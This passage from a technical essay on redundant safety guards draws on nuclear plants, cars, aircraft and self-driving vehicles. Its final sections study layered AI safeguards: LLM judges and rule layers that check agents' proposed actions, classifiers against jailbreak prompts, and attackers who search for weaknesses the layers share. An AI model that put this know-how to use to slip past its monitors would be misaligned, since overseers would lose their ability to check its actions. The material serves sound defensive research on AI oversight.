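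The ladder is still safer to rely on than a pair of unassured systems. As long as the limitation system only removes demands, the accident rate cannot rise above the 10⁻³ a year that the shutdown system achieves without it. An assessor can claim more if the figure for the shutdown system holds for every type of demand, as a probability of imperfection does. If the shutdown system has a one in 10,000 chance of containing a design fault and faces one demand a year, design faults cause at most 10⁻⁴ accidents a year on average, however hard the remaining demands are. This bound leaves out hardware failures and any doubt about mistakes common to both systems.

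Hardware failures cause a different problem when demands are frequent. Suppose the shutdown system breaks down once in a hundred years on average, and nobody notices until the next annual test or the next demand. On average, a breakdown lasts half a year if only the test reveals it, so the pfd is about 0.005. The table compares the product of demand rate and pfd with the actual accident rate, for demands that arrive at random:

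| Demands a year | Demand rate × pfd | Actual accidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.0099 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.0090 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.0037 |
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

With 100 demands a year, almost every breakdown leads to an accident. Reducing the demands to ten a year hardly helps, because one will still arrive before the next test. Reducing them from one a year to one in ten years prevents most of the accidents. HSE's guidance allows for this by using a pfd for systems that face no more than about one demand a year, and a failure rate per hour for those that face more.

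Having three systems also loses its value if one broken sensor can give false readings to all of them. An ordinary system can create demands on safety systems as well as prevent them, so in the draft principles ONR expects designers to show that the ordinary system's faults and spurious trips will not make those demands too frequent.

A designer may also respond to reduced demands by building a weaker safety system. Staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American defence nuclear sites, criticised the design of a waste treatment plant for this reason. The contractor had given several safety systems a lower reliability than they would have needed without other protection layers. This made those layers important to safety, but the plant's safety documents did not identify them and no procedures controlled their operation. If one of them had failed unnoticed, the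 plant's safety systems would have been weaker than its hazards required.

### Splitting a requirement in cars and aircraft

The standards for cars and aircraft set how rigorously engineers must develop each part. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). Below them is QM (quality management), where ordinary good practice is enough.

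Under ISO 26262, engineers may split a requirement between two elements that can each fulfil it. An ASIL D requirement can become C and A, B and B, or D and QM. If we count QM as 0 and A to D as 1 to 4, the levels in each split add up to 4. Adding levels resembles multiplying failure probabilities, which adds their orders of magnitude. But the levels describe the rigour of development, and the standard doesn't assign a probability to design faults. Engineers must also analyse how the two elements could fail together, to show that they are sufficiently independent. Two copies of the same software do not meet this condition.

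A QM element is the nearest equivalent of an unassured guard. It adds nothing to the sum, so its partner must still meet ASIL D in full. When engineers split a requirement between a function and a mechanism that monitors it, ISO 26262 recommends giving the monitor the higher level, partly because monitors tend to be smaller and simpler. A car maker can therefore add a guard to reduce the requirements on a complex primary system, but only if the guard is assured.

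For self-driving vehicles, *Mitigating potential deviations* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov) recommends using diversity without assuming independent failure, and basing estimates of correlation on experimental data where possible. Tests of an experimental self-driving golf cart show that a seemingly separate guard can fail where it is needed. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) reports that the cart's safety monitor used lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to find obstacles in the camera's blind spot. In the laboratory, the lidar failed to detect an obstacle there or misjudged its distance, a problem that had not appeared in a fully simulated environment.

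Aircraft developers follow ARP4754, a set of guidelines that assigns functions a development assurance level from A, the strictest, to E. A function whose failure alone could be catastrophic needs level A. If a catastrophe requires errors in two independent functions, developers can put one at level A and the other as low as C, or both at level B. Neither can go below C, even if the catastrophe also requires errors in other functions. A guard at level D or E therefore doesn't lower the level required of the function it guards.

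ARP4754 also separates two senses of independence. Functions are independent if they differ enough that their requirements are unlikely to contain the same error. Items, such as computers and their software, are independent if developers build them differently enough that they are unlikely to contain the same development error. If two teams program different computers from one set of requirements, the items may be independent even though the functions are not. Developers can then relax the levels of the two items, but they must keep the function at level A because a wrong requirement would affect both items. Neither kind of independence relaxes the numerical targets for random hardware failures.

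### Are the limits more than judgements?

The rules for chemical plants, reactors, cars and aircraft all make credit depend on demonstrated separation, and none lets an owner simply multiply the two systems' failure figures. If an assessor multiplies by a claimed pfd of p but the guard misses everything that the primary misses, the estimated probability that both fail is too low by a factor of 1/p. That factor is 10,000 for a claimed pfd of 10⁻⁴, but only 10 for a claimed pfd of 0.1. Limiting how low a pfd can be claimed therefore also limits the error from wrongly assuming independence.

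The particular numbers are harder to defend. ONR itself called the 10⁻⁵ limit a judgement. Marszal says analysts already used the factor of 10 in the early 1990s, and that the committee allowed two control-system functions per scenario because one seemed too restrictive. His fault trees support allowing two, but a fault tree can represent only the dependencies an analyst has thought of, and checklists for the beta-factor model have the same weakness.

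A single cap is also the same for good and bad guards. Suppose one control-system function misses 2% of the demands that reach it, and another misses 50% because it shares a weakness with the layer before it. The first reduces risk by a factor of 50 and the second by a factor of 2. If both pass the same review, engineers may claim a factor of 10 for each, which is a fifth of what the first provides and five times what the second does. The cap limits what engineers may claim but does not guarantee that the guard achieves it.

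The objection is less serious for the factor of 10 than for the nuclear limit, because plants can gather evidence about the factor of 10. A control-system function that has to act three times a year will face about 30 demands in ten years, enough to show whether it fails on half of them. An owner who kept those records could replace the committee's judgement with data. Supporting a common-cause figure of 10⁻⁵ in the same way would take about 300,000 demands without a failure, or about 150,000 years for a reactor protection system that faces two demands a year.

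## When does adding a guard make a system less dependable?

A guard can cause accidents as well as prevent them, so even an assessor who gives it no credit may be too generous. A pure one-out-of-two guard is guaranteed not to add missed demands only if it does nothing else and the primary stays the same. But a real guard sometimes acts when it should not, and people may build and operate the primary differently once they know a guard is there.

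### The cost of false alarms

Littlewood and Rushby add the risk from missed demands to the risk from false alarms. In slightly simplified notation, their sum for a one-out-of-two system is:

risk per year ≤ c × d × (C + PA × PB) + a × FA + b × FB × QB

Here d is the number of demands a year and c is the cost of missing one. As before, C is the assessor's probability of a fault common to both systems, PA is the primary's pfd and PB is the probability that the guard is imperfect. The primary raises FA false alarms a year, at a cost of a each. QB is the probability that the guard has a fault that causes false alarms, in which case it raises FB a year at a cost of b each. The costs a and b can differ because the two systems may shut a reactor down in different ways, for example by dropping the control rods or adding a neutron absorber.

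For an unassured guard, PB and QB are both close to 1. The assessor then gets no credit for the missed demands that the guard prevents but must count its false alarms in full, so adding the guard raises the limit on the total risk by b × FB.

This limit may be unfair to a guard that in fact catches most of the primary's failures. To find its actual effect, suppose that every missed demand is an accident. Let pA be the primary's pfd, m the conditional miss probability, f the number of false alarms that the guard raises in a year, and h the chance that a false alarm causes an accident. The guard prevents more accidents than it causes if:

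d × pA × (1 − m) > f × h

Suppose a reactor overheats once in ten years and the primary's pfd is 10⁻³. Without a guard there are 0.1 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴ accidents a year, so a guard that never missed a demand could prevent at most 10⁻⁴ a year. If that guard also shuts the reactor down needlessly once a year, it raises 10,000 false alarms for each accident it prevents. If one needless shutdown in a thousand leads to an accident, the guard causes 10⁻³ accidents a year, and the plant has ten times as many accidents as it had without the guard.

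The same guard could be well worth having beside a worse primary. If the reactor overheated once a year and the primary missed one demand in a hundred, the guard could prevent up to 10⁻² accidents a year while still causing 10⁻³. Improving the primary reduces the good a guard can do but not the harm from its false alarms.

Limiting false alarms to even one a year is hard. Protection systems typically read their sensors and decide whether to act many times a second. A guard that does so ten times a second makes about 315 million decisions a year, nearly all of them when there is no demand, and it can wrongly decide to act in only one of those cases.

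The chance that a false alarm does harm also depends on when it happens. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly on 12 May 1997. Monitoring software checked whether the data arriving over an electronic link were physically plausible, and treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of a faulty link. The stalled aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the software reset the link, and the main instruments went blank for a while as the pilots were trying to recover.

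This false alarm was likely only in an emergency, because calm flight does not produce such roll rates. A reset in calm flight would probably have been a nuisance, so an average value of h over all phases of flight would have badly understated the danger. Littlewood and Rushby also point out that the monitor did not fail, because it did what its designers required. Proving that it met its requirements would not have revealed the problem.

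### When the guard changes the rest of the system

A guard can cause harm that doesn't show up in a count of false alarms. For example, a self-driving car's guard might brake hard whenever an object is within a metre of the car's path. The car could safely pass a parked van at 80 centimetres, but the guard would stop it, so the developers program the primary system to swing into the opposite lane instead. The guard then seldom intervenes and raises few false alarms, but the car meets oncoming traffic more often. If this raises the primary system's dangerous failures from one to three in ten years, and the guard catches half of them, the car has 50% more accidents than it would without the guard.

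A guard may also need extra logic to decide which of the two systems controls the rods or the brakes. If that logic can block a correct command from the primary, the pair is no longer a pure one-out-of-two system. If s is the probability that the logic blocks both systems on a demand, the pair's pfd is about s + pA × m. For example, if the primary's pfd is 10⁻⁴, the guard misses a tenth of the primary's failures and s is 2 × 10⁻⁴, the pair's pfd is 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, about twice that of the primary alone.

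In *Redundancy in Designs*, Yellman (2006) distinguishes failures that one component induces in another from failures with a common cause outside both. Diverse design mainly addresses common causes and does little to stop a guard from interfering with its primary. Bloomfield and Rushby also note that failures in complex systems often come from unforeseen interactions among components that all work as specified.

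In the Airbus A340 fuel emergency of February 2005, described earlier, a component failed and a rule disabled the backup warning. *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (Barnett, 2007) is the official British account. Each of the aircraft's four engines draws fuel from its own inner wing tank, which the two fuel computers refill from the other tanks. About three hours after take-off, the computer in control stopped sending both commands and warnings. The other did not take over, probably because it rated its own condition as worse.

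Almost eight hours later, one engine ran out of fuel over the Netherlands, with more than 11 tonnes still in the centre and tail tanks. A second engine began to lose power but recovered when the pilots opened valves that let the engines share fuel. Littlewood and Rushby instead describe both engines as having flamed out. The aircraft landed safely in Amsterdam on three engines.

The separate fuel-level device was designed to send a signal when 704 to 840 kilograms remained in the first engine's tank. The tank was losing about 1,000 kilograms every half hour, so the signal would have come 20 to 25 minutes before the engine stopped. But the warning computers used the device's signal only if both fuel computers had failed, and one was still sending data.

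Littlewood and Rushby suggest that this rule was meant to avoid false alarms, since a working fuel computer has more sensor data and can estimate the fuel level more accurately. That is a sensible reason to prefer the fuel computer's reading when the two disagree. But the rule meant that the backup could help only with failures the warning computers had already detected. If those computers fail to detect 30% of the primary's failures, such a backup misses at least 30% of them, however good its own sensors are.

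Another check had failed. Each fuel computer contained a processor that was meant to shut off the computer's outputs if an expected low-fuel warning did not appear, so that the other computer could take control. A programming error in the version then in use had removed this ability.

After the incident, Airbus developed new wiring and software so that either source could trigger the low-fuel warning. This may produce more false alarms, but pilots need only check the fuel system when one occurs. European rules at the time required an independent low-fuel warning on helicopters but not on large airliners, and Barnett recommended extending the requirement.

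### When people rely on the guard

The fuel computers had also been raising false alarms. Each had a monitor that checked its commands, and the monitor reported a fault when the clocks of the two processors drifted apart. Barnett found such reports on an average of 39% of the airline's flights with this type of aircraft over about three months. The airline told pilots that they did not have to log a single fault if one reset cleared it. On the day of the incident, the crew reset both computers before departure. When one reported another fault after take-off and a reset did not clear it, they continued without particular concern. Barnett does not think the clock problem alone caused the fuel emergency, but crews had come to treat fault reports as routine because of it.

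The pilots were not required to check how the fuel was distributed, and they expected an amber indication if anything was wrong. Between the end of the transfers and the engine failure, they opened the fuel display six times, never for more than about 12 seconds. Barnett writes that the automation "subtly encourages reliance" on the fuel computers and warning system.

Developers can come to rely on a guard in the same way. Suppose a primary has a pfd of 10⁻⁴, but its developers test it less once they know that a guard will check it, and its pfd rises to 10⁻³. If the guard misses a fraction m = 20% of the primary's failures, the pair's pfd is 2 × 10⁻⁴, twice the primary's original pfd. In general, adding the guard lowers the pfd only if the primary's own pfd rises by a factor of less than 1/m, which is five in this example.

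This calculation assumes that the guard catches the new failures as often as the old ones. It may catch them more often, since careless work could introduce simple mistakes that are easy to detect. If the guard missed only 5% of the additional failures, the pair's pfd would be 0.2 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.05 × 9 × 10⁻⁴ = 6.5 × 10⁻⁵, an improvement on the primary alone. A guard can therefore be worth adding even if it leads to some loss of care, but its owner would need to know what kinds of mistake result.

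Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, makes the general case that redundancy can backfire. He was responding to calls for more security officers at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He gives three reasons why more officers might mean less security:

- **Common-mode error.** An added component can bring down the whole system. Institutional Investor's *Fail Safe Operations Failing to Be Safe* repeats two of his examples. Extra engines protect an aircraft against losing all its power, but any of them might explode. Likewise, any extra officer might be working for the attackers.
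- **Social shirking.** Each officer makes less effort because others are also on watch.
- **Overcompensation.** People who feel better protected take greater risks.

In a reply published in the same issue of the journal, Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepts the warning but shows how much the conclusion depends on assumed numbers. In Sagan's model of shirking, a single officer has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each additional officer lowers everyone's chance by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplies everyone's chance by 0.85 or 0.95 for each addition. The table gives the chance that at least one officer succeeds, if their successes are otherwise independent:

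| Number of officers | Subtract 15 points each time | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | 99.8% |

Bunn finds multiplication more plausible, since many facilities employ large forces and the people who run them evidently do not believe that a sixth officer makes the other five useless. He also describes ways that more guards can improve security. Officers at some plants told interviewers that they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, so having more colleagues might make each of them more likely to fight. A larger force can also require two people to be present for critical tasks, which makes it harder for one traitor to do damage.

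There is little direct evidence on either side. Bunn knew of no public data on how strong Sagan's effects are, but interviews suggested three problems at some nuclear plants after regulators responded to the 2001 attacks by ordering tighter security: longer hours left officers overtired, hurried hiring weakened background checks, and concern about profits held down pay. These problems support Sagan's warning, though they are not among his three reasons for it. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's reasons, including common-mode error. *Redundancy and Reliability* describes a model in which people who can rely on one another reduce their efforts so much that the larger system is less reliable. These models show that redundancy can backfire under certain assumptions, but not that it usually does. Paté-Cornell,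 Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, hold that a redundant component generally lowers the probability of failure, though at a cost.

Only part of Sagan's argument applies directly to a hard-wired guard, because shirking is something people do. But adding a guard could lead the people who build, maintain and supervise the primary system to shirk, and that effect has not been measured either.

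### Should the guard intervene or only warn?

A designer can combine these effects in one test. Let d′ and pA′ be the demand rate and the primary's pfd after the guard is installed, allowing for changes in how people build and use the primary. To a close approximation, a guard with the power to intervene reduces accidents if:

d′ × (s + pA′ × m) + f × h < d × pA

Suppose a system meets one demand a year and its primary has a pfd of 10⁻³, so it has 10⁻³ accidents a year. A guard is added that catches 80% of the primary's failures. But adding it also raises demands to 1.2 a year, doubles the primary's pfd, and introduces connecting logic that blocks both systems on one demand in 10,000. The guard also raises a false alarm every two years, and each false alarm has a 4 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident. The total is 1.2 × (10⁻⁴ + 4 × 10⁻⁴) + 2 × 10⁻⁴ = 8 × 10⁻⁴ accidents a year. The guard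 therefore reduces accidents by only a fifth, although none of its side effects looks serious by itself.

Designers can start with a simpler check that does not require m. If f × h is greater than d × pA, the guard's false alarms cause more accidents than the primary would without a guard, so the guard should not be able to intervene, however well it detects real demands. The reactor guard with one false alarm a year fails this check.

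A guard that passes still needs some evidence about m, because a guard that catches none of the primary's failures can only do harm. This evidence may not need to be strong. In the earlier example of the worse primary, the guard caused 10⁻³ accidents a year and could prevent up to 10⁻². If it has no other side effects, it is worth having as long as it catches more than a tenth of the primary's failures. Catching two out of two representative failures would be enough to establish this with 95% confidence, because a guard that catches no more than a tenth has at most a 1% chance of catching both.

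Where the designer cannot estimate f, h or m, the guard should only warn, if somebody has time to respond. Littlewood and Rushby explain that a warning needs less assurance because a false alarm does less harm. If a false alarm has severe consequences, they suggest that the probability of a fault that causes one may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶, although failure-free testing of the monitor could relax this to around 10⁻³. A much weaker claim is enough for a fuel monitor whose alarm only sends the pilots to a troubleshooting procedure.

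A warning helps only if a person acts on it. If u is the chance that the person fails to respond correctly, the conditional miss probability rises from m to m + (1 − m) × u. With m at 0.2 and u at 0.1, the result is 0.28. If people have learned to ignore the warning after frequent false alarms and u has risen to 0.5, the result is 0.6. On the A340, 20 minutes would have been ample time to move fuel. But a driver who has half a second to brake gets almost no benefit from a warning, so a guard for that situation has to intervene or be left out.

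A trial period in which the guard only warns can also supply some of the missing figures. Engineers can count how often the guard would have intervened needlessly and how many of the primary's failures it detected. If there are no false alarms in three years, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below one a year. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in ten years would take thirty years without a false alarm on a single plant, or one year on thirty cars that drive in similar conditions. But such a trial cannot show how people will behave once the guard can intervene. The owner therefore has to keep counting the primary's failures afterwards, including those that the guard catches.

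## What changes when the guard is machine-learned or an attacker chooses the inputs?

A trial tests a guard only in the situations that arise during the trial. This limit matters more for a guard trained on examples, because nobody can say how it will behave in an unfamiliar situation. It matters most when an attacker chooses the inputs, because the attacker will look for situations that the trial left out.

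### Crude guards and guards that nobody can assure

Bloomfield and Rushby divide what a self-driving car needs to know into two models. The local model describes the car's surroundings, such as the road layout and the positions of vehicles and pedestrians. The domain model describes how these things move, including braking distances and human reaction times. Engineers can write a domain model by hand and use conventional software to check each planned manoeuvre against it. The local model is harder to build because it depends on camera, radar and lidar data, which usually takes machine learning to interpret, and if it is wrong, even a rigorous check of the manoeuvre is unreliable.

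Conventional software can build a crude local model, as some automatic emergency brakes do, but a guard that relies on one covers only some hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an American study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories, only some of which are forward collisions. They also cite American Automobile Association tests in which current emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections. A guard with machine-learned perception could cover more hazards, but nobody can assure it.

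Bloomfield and Rushby also describe a contrary view. Accidents can begin in many ways, but in the last second a car can do little except brake or swerve. A few simple guards might therefore be enough, if engineers could show that the guards always choose the right response. The guards would still have to avoid braking for harmless objects.

Designers can sometimes escape the dilemma by changing the task. A driverless shuttle bus on an isolated track does not need sophisticated perception. For ordinary roads, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several assured guards, each specialised for a narrow set of driving conditions. One guard could use forward radar and emergency braking in dense traffic, while another could use cameras to look further ahead on a highway and slow the car. An assured detector would have to recognise the conditions and select the guard. If it selected the wrong one 1% of the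 times a guard was needed, even perfect guards could miss up to 1% of the primary's failures.

### When the guard shares the primary's local model

Several proposed guards for self-driving cars check only the planned actions. One of them, REDriver, compares planned trajectories with Chinese traffic law. Bloomfield and Rushby object that these guards get their model of the car's surroundings from the primary system. If the primary system fails to detect a pedestrian, the pedestrian will be missing from the guard's model too, and the guard will approve a plan that hits them.

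Suppose 90% of a primary's dangerous failures begin with a wrong local model and 10% with a bad plan. A guard that catches every bad plan but shares the local model still misses 90% of the failures, so it reduces them by a factor of only 1.1. If engineers give the guard separate perception that misses a fifth of what the primary's perception misses, the conditional miss probability falls to 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The guard then reduces the failures by a factor of more than five, although its checks on plans have not improved.

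The guard's separate perception could use its own sensors or process the same sensor data with different software. It could also build a simpler local model. To predict what people will do next, the primary has to distinguish cyclists from pedestrians and even notice where a driver is looking. The guard could just detect that something is there and keep the car well away from it. It couldn't then misclassify the object, although glare could still hide the object from both systems. Bloomfield and Rushby find it intuitive that the simpler model could be more trustworthy, but they think it is hard to provide credible assurance of this.

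Two local models will also disagree. The templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) include a sample claim that a car's object detection was inconsistent with its other sensors twice a mile on average. The figure is only an illustration, but at that rate a guard that braked at every disagreement would make the car unusable.

### How combining sensors can lose a detection

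Engineers can avoid managing two local models by combining the sensors' data into one, which they call sensor fusion. This adds a step that can fail even when the sensors work. On 18 March 2018 in Arizona, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. Bloomfield and Rushby take the following timeline from the official accident report:

| Seconds before impact | Sensor | Classification of the pedestrian |
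|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar | Vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar | Other |
| 4.2 | Lidar | Vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Lidar | Alternately vehicle and other |
| 2.6 | Lidar | Bicycle |
| 1.5 | Lidar | Unknown |
| 1.2 | Lidar | Bicycle |

The car combined results from its cameras, radar and lidar by a priority scheme. Its classification of the pedestrian kept changing, partly because each sensor's software changed its identification and partly because the scheme switched from one sensor to another. As a result, the tracking software never established a trajectory for her, even though the car had detected her in some form for several seconds.

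A one-out-of-two system needs only one detection, but the Uber car also needed its software to turn the detections into a consistent track. Suppose that radar and lidar each miss 1% of pedestrians and fail independently. Together they miss one pedestrian in 10,000. If the fusion software then loses 1% of the pedestrians they detect, the car misses about 1.01% of them, slightly more than it would with a single sensor and no fusion.

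Bloomfield and Rushby call the car's method of fusion particularly poor. Better methods are now in use, but nobody knows how to assure those either. Bloomfield and Rushby still prefer one combined local model to two separate ones, if the combination is principled. In their preferred design, the car uses its local model to predict its next sensor readings, and treats a large error as a sign that the model is wrong. If a vehicle ahead suddenly disappears, for example, the car can allow for the possibility that an undetected white truck is hiding it, and slow down or change lanes. They think this could justify modest confidence, which would be enough to claim that an assured emergency brake will rarely have to act.

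### Rare cases that do not thin out

Collecting more training data may not solve the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that difficult cases do not seem to "thin out" as more miles are driven. The distribution of these cases appears to have a fat tail, meaning that very rare situations together make up a substantial share of the total.

Suppose a car meets a difficult situation once every 1,000 miles. If there are only ten types, each arising once every 10,000 miles, a million miles of driving will include about a hundred examples of each, and developers can find and correct all ten. If there are instead 100,000 types, each arising once every 100 million miles, a million miles will still include about a thousand difficult situations, but nearly all will be of different types. Correcting every one reduces the rate of difficult situations by only about 1%.

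A separately trained guard helps very little in the second case. If the guard's developers collect their own million miles of data, and each network handles only the types in its training data, the guard's data will include about 1% of the types missing from the primary's. The guard will therefore miss about 99% of the primary's failures.

Real networks do better than this when they can apply what they learned from one situation to a similar one. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an accident in which a pedestrian was thrown under the wheels of a Cruise robotaxi. They doubt that any test set would have included this, but expect training to include other objects under the wheels, such as traffic cones. A guard helps in such a case only if it generalises where the primary does not, and we can't determine that by counting the miles in each training set.

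### How often do AI models make the same mistakes?

Researchers have more data on language models, which many people can run on the same questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from another. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer among the questions both got wrong.

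On the leaderboard with 71 models, each question had three wrong answers, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The actual average was 60%. On the other leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often. So did pairs in which both models were more accurate, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for shared companies and, where they knew it, shared architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a different measure of similarity, one that adjusts for accuracy. It also found, according to Kim and colleagues, that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

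These percentages describe what happens once both models are wrong, so they do not show how often both are wrong. They are directly relevant to a guard that answers the same question as the primary and objects if the answers differ. Such a guard misses an error only if it makes the same one:

P(guard misses the error) = P(guard is wrong | primary is wrong) × P(same answer | both are wrong)

If the guard is wrong on half of the questions that the primary gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the primary in 60% of those cases, it misses 30% of the primary's errors. With random agreement it would miss about 17%. The guard therefore reduces undetected errors by a factor of 3.3 instead of 6. Part of the agreement may arise because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but this does not reduce the number of errors the guard misses, because it faces the same tempting answers.

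### Joint misses in layered safeguards

Language-model agents use software tools to take actions such as deleting a database, and developers often check each proposed action before it goes ahead. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often such checks fail together. The study ran five checks, a rule layer of 174 fixed text patterns and four language models acting as judges, on 560 actions that they should have blocked. In the next table, Claude Opus is the first check. It missed 61 of the 560 actions, counting referrals to a human as misses.

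| Second check | Missed alone, out of 560 | Missed out of Opus's 61 | Conditional miss probability | Improvement on Opus alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 107 | 53 | 87% | 1.2 times |
| Claude Haiku | 76 | 35 | 57% | 1.7 times |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | 27 | 44% | 2.3 times |
| Rule layer | 78 | 7 | 11% | 8.7 times |

On their own, Haiku and the rule layer missed almost the same number of actions, but Haiku missed five times as many of the actions that Opus had missed. GPT-5.5, from a different company, had the lowest miss rate of the four, but it still missed far more of the actions Opus had missed than the rule layer did. When Yang added a judge from a third company, its failures were about as dependent on the other judges' failures as those were on each other.

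An additional pack of rules cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but each action it newly caught had already been caught by at least three of the four judges. The pack therefore added nothing to a stack that contained the rule layer and any three judges.

The result for GPT-5.5 depends heavily on whether referrals to a human count as catches. It referred 47 of the 560 actions. If referrals count, GPT-5.5 missed only 8 actions, including 6 of the 59 that Opus missed under the same rule, so it would look about as useful a second check as the rule layer. Counting them is reasonable only if somebody reads the referrals and decides correctly, and Yang had no data on that.

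The rule layer missed 7 of the 61 actions. If these were a random sample of future actions, the method for recorded failures would support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the rule layer reduces Opus's misses nearly fivefold. They are not a random sample, because its developers had used many of the 560 test actions to improve its rules. On 87 actions from areas that the rules did not target, such as cloud services, the rule layer missed 46. Even if it failed independently of Opus there, it would reduce misses by a factor of less than two.

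Yang also tested whether the rule layer and the judges fail independently, and could not establish that they do for any of the four pairs. The data showed no clear dependence, but there were too few joint misses to rule out moderate dependence.

Evidence about a machine-learned guard can also become outdated when its supplier changes the model. In Yang's main test, the Sonnet judge was Claude Sonnet 5, which let through 95 of the 560 dangerous actions and stopped 4 of the 379 harmless ones. An older version, Claude Sonnet 4.6, let through 21 of the dangerous actions and stopped 76 of the harmless ones. Dangerous actions that were referred count as caught in both results. The supplier's service also answered 50 of 112 batches of Opus requests with an older version than Yang had asked for. A developer who doesn't record which model answered each request could miss such a change.

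In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) studied seven safeguards meant to stop a language model from answering harmful requests. One was a separate classifier that screens prompts and responses. On its own, the main model, a small open one from 2023, gave harmful answers to about 588 of 800 prompts designed to get past safeguards. Adding the classifier reduced this to about 11. The classifier therefore missed around 2% of the model's failures, which is much better than any of the second checks in Yang's experiment.

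Four of the other six safeguards let nearly all 800 prompts through at the setting Alotaibi and Ahmed had chosen, which blocked only 1% of ordinary instructions to avoid false alarms. These four failed on almost exactly the same prompts, mostly because they blocked so few. A high correlation between two guards' failures can therefore mean that neither guard works, and testers can recognise this only if they also have results for the unguarded system.

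### Do developers measure joint failure?

AI developers are often advised to put several layers of protection around their systems. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) recommends that developers of the most advanced systems adopt "multiple independent measures" for high-priority risks. It illustrates the danger of relying on too few layers with an accident in January 1961, when an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the aircraft's break-up defeated two more, and only the last prevented a detonation. The accident is a good argument for a fourth layer, but it is also an example of common-cause failure, since a single event disabled three of the four mechanisms.

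A year later, Bloomfield and Rushby's *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) found that none of the company or national AI safety frameworks it examined mentioned diversity or defence in depth. The frameworks relied on weaker measures, such as having testers try to provoke bad behaviour and then adjusting the model. An interim international report on AI safety had discussed layered protection, but Bloomfield and Rushby wanted developers to build it into their systems.

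By 2026, layering safeguards was standard advice for language models. Alotaibi and Ahmed report that operational guidance recommends it on the explicit ground that different safeguards probably make uncorrelated mistakes. They also report that security researchers had not measured this for any pair of safeguards. Yang found no earlier study of joint failure in such a stack except theirs, which did not answer Yang's question because it excluded agents' actions.

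Some proposals do allow for dependence. *SAGE* (2026), which describes layered controls for generative AI, calls independence "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact". Layers may share training data, an underlying model, a list of forbidden topics or the computers that they run on. If γ is the probability of a common cause that defeats all the layers, and δ is the highest joint miss probability that the developer will accept, then the layers' other failures must satisfy:

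product of the layers' miss probabilities ≤ (δ − γ) / (1 − γ)

This applies if those other failures are independent. If the target is one in 1,000 and the common cause has a probability of one in 2,000, the product can be at most about one in 2,000. This is a rearrangement of the earlier formula for shared components, so again extra layers cannot make up for a common cause that is more likely than the target allows.

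A claim that tests have shown independence needs the same care. One sample claim by Bloomfield and colleagues is that sensor failures "have been observed to be independent with 90% confidence", based on a million miles of driving. It is meant as an example, but it would be a poor one to copy, for the reasons Butler and Finelli gave.

In 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby set a more demanding condition, that AI-based checkers be diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor. Such a checker would help even if its failures were not independent of the system's, because a pair misses no more demands than its better member. An unassured guard cannot meet this condition.

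### When an attacker chooses the inputs

A probability of failure on demand (pfd) is an average over the demands a system meets in operation. An attacker, unlike an overheating reactor, can seek out the conditions in which both protection systems fail. Littlewood and Strigini extended the theory of diversity to security in 2004. As Alotaibi and Ahmed summarise the point, the common cause of failure in security is the adversary, who can look for any weaknesses the layers share.

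In an earlier example, 1% of demands were hard and two systems each failed on 1% of those, so both failed on one in a million random demands. An attacker who can recognise hard demands and submits only those gets past both systems once in 10,000 attempts on average. Over 10,000 different attempts, the chance of at least one success is 63%, compared with 1% for random demands. The attacker may also be able to reuse an input that works, since ordinary software that fails on an input usually fails on it again. In the 1986 experiment, only two of the million inputs made eight student programs fail together, but anyone who knew one of those inputs could have defeated all eight every time.

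An attacker may also be able to raise the earlier bound for a possibly perfect guard by picking demands on which the primary is certain to fail. The bound is then just the probability that the guard is imperfect. If the primary fails with probability 10⁻³ per demand and the guard has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound rises from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻². Further attempts don't raise it, because a perfect guard has no fault to find. The bound covers only the demands and inputs for which the guard is perfect, and an attacker might deceive the guard's sensors instead. It again doesn't help with an unassured guard.

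Attackers also make it harder to say what a test of two layers has measured. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three things that a tester could count:

- the harmful requests for which an attacker can find some way past each layer separately
- the individual prompts that get past both layers
- the requests on which an attacker succeeds against the complete system

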